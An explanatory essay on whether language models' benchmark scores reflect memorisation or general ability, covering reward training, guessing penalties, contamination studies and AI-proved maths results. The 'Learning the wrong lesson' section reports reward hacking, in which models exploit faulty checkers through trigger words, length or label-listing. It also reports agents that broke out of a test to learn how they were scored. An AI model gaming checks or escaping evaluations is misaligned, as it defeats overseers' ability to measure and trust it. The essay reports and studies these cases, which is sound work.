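The model also did worse on MATH-500 when the researchers put each question in a chat format, and much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it back to the level it had without that format.

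Other studies leave the question open. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the safety limit has too small an effect to explain them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's original data, though that wouldn't rule out leaked test questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), models received random rewards for responding to meaningless strings of text. The results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Asking a model for maths seems to be enough to bring out some of its existing ability, which random rewards can then strengthen.

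For readers of benchmark scores, the size of the effect matters more than the disagreement. Accurate rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without that comparison, the whole gain would have looked like progress in maths.

### When guessing pays

Right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing, so a model may not learn what its developer wants even when its answers are checked accurately. Kalai and colleagues tabulated ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

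They propose stating a confidence level *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should say that it doesn't know. Some exams for people, including India's JEE entrance exam, also deduct marks for wrong answers.

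The same arithmetic affects what a model learns from rewards. Suppose that in eight attempts at a hard question, a model makes one lucky guess and three wrong ones and says "I don't know" four times. The group-relative rule then gives:

| Attempt | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | 2.65 | 1.26 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.38 | −1.26 |
| Each "I don't know" | −0.38 | 0.63 |

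Without a penalty, the four guesses score a total of 1.51 and the four admissions of ignorance −1.51, so training makes guessing more likely. With the penalty, the totals are −2.53 and 2.53, so training makes guessing less likely.

Experiments suggest this can work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. But a fixed penalty trains a model for only one level of caution. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, which may suit a pub quiz but not a question about drug doses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a single model to follow whatever confidence level it is given.

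### Learning the wrong lesson

Reward can also correlate with a feature that is easier to learn than the intended skill. Li and colleagues found this while training a model to judge whether solutions to maths, programming and logic problems were correct. By accident, all their correct examples came from one family of models, which wrote long answers, and all their incorrect examples came from another, which wrote short ones. The model learned to judge solutions by their length and style. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced set of solutions stopped improving.

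The judge's written reasoning still looked like careful checking of the maths, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the examples so that length no longer predicted correctness.

Li and colleagues argue that training tends to settle on whichever usable signal is easiest to learn, though they acknowledge that this is a pattern observed in practice and doesn't follow from their theorem. This tendency would also explain why Lin's models ignored instructions that never changed, since the cards or the position of the boxes were enough to get every training example right.

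The group-relative rule shows how a shortcut can take over. Suppose a faulty checker also accepts any answer containing the word "python". In eight attempts at a hard question, one is right and three wrong ones contain the word. All four get a reward of 1, so each scores +1, and the other four score −1. Training therefore reinforces the word three times as much as the correct solution, and more attempts will contain it next time. Once every attempt does, all eight rewards are the same and every score is 0, so training does nothing to move the model back to solving the problem.

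Egashira and colleagues built a checker with this fault, and Gupta and Joshi describe the results. The model ended up getting 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the faulty checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly" instead, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The harm a shortcut did depended on how often the model used it at the start and how much it added to the reward.

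Reward mistakes that follow no pattern do much less damage, because a model can't learn to cause them. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. That result may be too optimistic, because Wu and colleagues found signs that this model had also seen MATH-500 questions.

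Models also find shortcuts that nobody planted. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find the rule behind the labels on a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether a model had labelled each example correctly. Models trained with rewards often listed the labels instead of giving a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. This is close to what people fear from students who work for marks, but the models were rewarded for correct answers, not for outperforming anyone.

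More capable models may also look for information about how they are scored. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were being scored.

Developers can limit the damage by occasionally using a more reliable checker. In Egashira's experiments, using an accurate checker at every tenth step was enough when the fault had only held accuracy back. When the fault had caused a collapse, the accurate checker was needed at every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger word.

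## How models do on questions with no answer to recall

If models' high scores came only from memorised answers, models should do little better than guessing on questions whose answers they can't have seen. Researchers have tested this with new versions of old benchmarks. Mathematicians now have a harder test, because AI systems have begun to solve previously unsolved problems.

### A rewritten maths test

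GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, dates from 2021, and by June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) investigated how far such scores depended on models having seen the questions. They commissioned a matching test called GSM1k. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, without using a language model. The researchers kept all 1,205 new problems private.

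A lower score on a remade test may only mean that the new questions are harder, as it probably did with the remade ImageNet pictures. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test. They solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five and were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both tests.

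The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less clearly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped. For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between two tests of this length, so a small drop is weak evidence about any single model.

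Even the models whose scores dropped most don't fit the extreme claim. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. It can't have done that by guessing, because the answers are whole numbers and the problems aren't multiple choice.

Memorised text explains only part of the drops in score. Scores tended to fall more for models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability, a sign that the questions were in their training data, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K questions, and their scores barely fell. The score of one maths model built on Mistral fell a lot, although the model gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training had passed on GSM8K's patterns of reasoning without the questions.

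Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so the researchers suspect that a strong enough model learns the method even when the test has leaked into its training data.

GSM1k is another form of the same test, so it can't show how broadly that method works. It would reveal Ana's memorised answers but not Ben's trick. Factory-GSM was a harder check because it also moved the problems to a new setting.

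### Newer tests

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow, so some researchers now have models write the questions. Islam and colleagues gave one model a textbook chapter and had it build a chain of solution steps, then write a question to fit them. A second model checked the steps. Experts then found errors in 3% of a random sample of the questions on machine learning and in none of those on finance. Published estimates of the error rate are 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

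The researchers discarded the easy and medium questions because these did little to separate the models. Many of them asked only for definitions, which a model could have learned from textbooks. Even when a question is new, a model may have memorised the facts needed to answer it.

Wrong answers can also show that a model isn't reciting. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models a set of medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. On one of these, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key said to check the pulse. A model that had memorised the key would have chosen the pulse check. However, if even one model had memorised the answer to a question, that question probably wouldn't be among the 107, so the example rules out memorisation of the whole key but not of parts of it.

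New tests with pictures give a more mixed result. *FlowBench* (2026) asks where things in a scene would be after something moves. On real images, two leading models beat people, even with the models set to low effort:

| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer, or further left | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Whether objects are within a given distance | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

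People often answered as if nothing had moved. They got 84% of questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when the movement changed the answer. But on simulated scenes, people beat every model that hadn't had extra training for the task. The comparisons between people and models are rough because they answered different subsets of the questions.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another new visual test, found much weaker results in some areas. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items in all three runs. A model can therefore do well on one kind of new question and badly on another, so neither "it memorises" nor "it understands" describes it very well.

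### Problems nobody had solved

Somebody still knows the answers to a remade test. The same is true of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems in July 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that because these puzzles have known answers, solving them didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute much to research.

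In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. By early December 2026, AI systems and people working closely with them had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls progress through existing lists of problems a crude measure of discovery, and ranking problems by mentions measures fame more than difficulty. These limits matter for estimating how much mathematics has sped up, but they matter less for whether models can do more than recall answers, because a model can't have recalled even one new proof.

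Many of the results came from a single release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems count as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, a program has checked the complete proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify step by step. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs.

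Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so searching for counterexamples, where a computer can try far more cases than a person, does not explain most of the models' success. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that their real part is always ½. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver along each edge of the strip, and these slivers get narrower further along it.

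OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about ½, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10⁸⁰, that is about 10⁷⁰ out of some 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, so the prediction is off by at most about one part in 50 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with internal Claude models, which lowers the limit to roughly *x*^(1/2), or 10⁴⁰ in this example.

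No proof of either result existed for a model to copy. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the October result without also proving the full hypothesis. A model may guess a letter or a number by luck, but not this proof, which runs to 199 pages and which a program has checked. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so the model is unlikely to have proved something easier by mistake.

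### What the proofs owe to memory

The models did rely on remembered methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Using a known method on two very different problems is transfer in the ordinary sense. Leech and colleagues describe the zeta proof as a new sieve that makes two existing methods work together. Clara uses memory in the same way when she multiplies.

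An obscure problem may be listed as "open" only because nobody has noticed the answer. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that early AI help with these problems was mostly searching the literature. A forgotten paper could explain some of those successes, but could hardly explain success on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had watched closely for more than a century.

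These results are still weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of about 9%. A mathematician who can check proofs can also discard every failure. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one proof.

These results are also limited evidence about other models or other work. Internal models at two companies produced the best-known proofs, and a small public model may have learned far less. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find some.

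### Getting easy questions right every time

In most work, unlike in proving theorems, one success in a hundred attempts is not enough. Someone processing invoices, for example, needs every one read correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote new questions that people find easy and arranged them in families of four close variants, 544 in all. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

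The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with the best at 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row will be right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A single-try score of 97% and a consistency score in the eighties can therefore reflect the same skill.

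The questions were new, so recall is a poor explanation for the mistakes. The best models could answer them on another try, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they included an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how models do on easy questions in general, and an ordinary sample of them would presumably have produced fewer errors.

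### What different benchmarks have in common

If high scores came only from memorised answers, a good score on one benchmark would say little about the next one, unless both had leaked. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates 264 models on a single scale. In essence, the index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses them so that

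1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

comes as close as possible to the actual scores. With *a* = 1, for example, a model with *C* = 3 should score 88% on a benchmark with *D* = 1 and 12% on one with *D* = 5. A model with *C* = 5 should score 98% and 50%.

Epoch first adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys, to make the benchmarks comparable. A score of 40% on a test with four options becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. An early version of FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark, had errors in 43% of its main questions. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%.

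When one number per model predicts most scores fairly well, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and call it a common factor. The pattern is evidence against pure recall, since memorised answers to a biology test don't help with a programming task. But a common factor describes the pattern without identifying its cause. Developers with the most money may train their models on more data and prepare them for more of the tests, and either would make scores rise together.

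When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same preparation, the agreement between benchmarks rose. It should have fallen if unequal preparation had been its main source. So the common factor probably reflects something broader than practice for particular tests.

A single number can still hide large differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of HumanSightBench's 21 abilities and tied for first in three, but it trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Epoch uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Its index therefore isn't designed to show the unreliability that Kelly and colleagues measured.

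### Scores and real work

Benchmarks can also mislead by testing only part of a job. METR reports in a research note that project maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers have to read the code and keep it working for years, so they may reject a working fix that is hard to follow or ignores the project's conventions.

A model could write every fix from scratch and still produce code that nobody wants to maintain, so this gap isn't evidence of recall. OpenAI also found that some of the tests reject valid fixes. Suppose 80 out of 100 fixes pass, and maintainers would accept 50 of those plus five that failed a faulty test. The benchmark score would be 80%, but 55% of the fixes would be useful.

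Finding security flaws in published software comes closer to a test on real work with no answer to recall, because nobody has reported the flaws yet. In its August 2026 discovery report, METR found that AI was credited in most of the extra flaws disclosed that year in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs. AI-credited flaws made up only a small part of the increase in Firefox, Microsoft's products and the overall databases.

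The more severe categories of flaw generally grew more slowly. Lists of flaws that attackers have used also grew much less than lists of all known flaws. So although AI is finding real faults that no benchmark contained, the number it finds probably overstates how much they matter, much as a benchmark can overstate the value of a working fix.

### Fodor's case against benchmarks

Before most of this evidence existed, Fodor (February 2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are a very poor measure of how well language models can generalise. Part of his argument is that developers train models for the tests. He compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which improves the score but makes it a worse guide to performance on other tasks. He adds that benchmark designers rarely show that their questions predict useful work. In interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make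 decisions about AI, most doubted that they could learn much about real tasks from the scores.

He also argues that the models learn superficial patterns instead of the structure of a problem. In one study he describes, BERT, an early language model, was almost perfect at logical deductions when the test problems were generated by the same random procedure as the training problems. When researchers used a slightly different procedure to generate the same kind of problem, its accuracy fell, and on the harder problems it did little better than guessing.

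Later models also lost points when researchers changed the questions. New names and numbers in GSM8K-style problems lowered scores by 1 to 9 points. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered them by up to 65 points, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, still lost 17. GPT-4 scored 65% on published physics questions and 26% on newly generated ones.

Fodor doubted that reasoning models would solve this. He thought they matched and imitated steps from their training data. He also thought that even the new problems in FrontierMath couldn't show otherwise, because a model only has to give a final number and might find it by a clever guess. He wanted independent tests on novel problems before anyone assumed that higher scores meant a similar gain in general ability.

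His criticism of the tests has held up well. The Apple researchers raised scores on ten benchmarks but lowered them on others, and newer models' lead on MMLU depended largely on the question format. METR's finding about code that couldn't be merged supports his point about relevance.

His view of the models has not held up as well. Changing names and numbers lowered scores by at most 9 points, about as much as the largest drops on GSM1k. Models that had only memorised answers would have dropped much further. The results with irrelevant details support him better, because they show that the models' method breaks easily. But the research mathematics of 2026 meets his demand for novel problems. It also answers his objection to FrontierMath, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. However they work internally, at least some models can now use what they learned on problems very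 unlike those in any test.

Fodor could reply that theorem proving doesn't require general intelligence. He already lists it with chess and Go among the tasks that machines can do without general intelligence. It is fair to warn that a proof about prime numbers doesn't show that a model can run an office. But this claim is narrower than his original one, because a system can learn the structure of mathematics and still miscount everyday objects.
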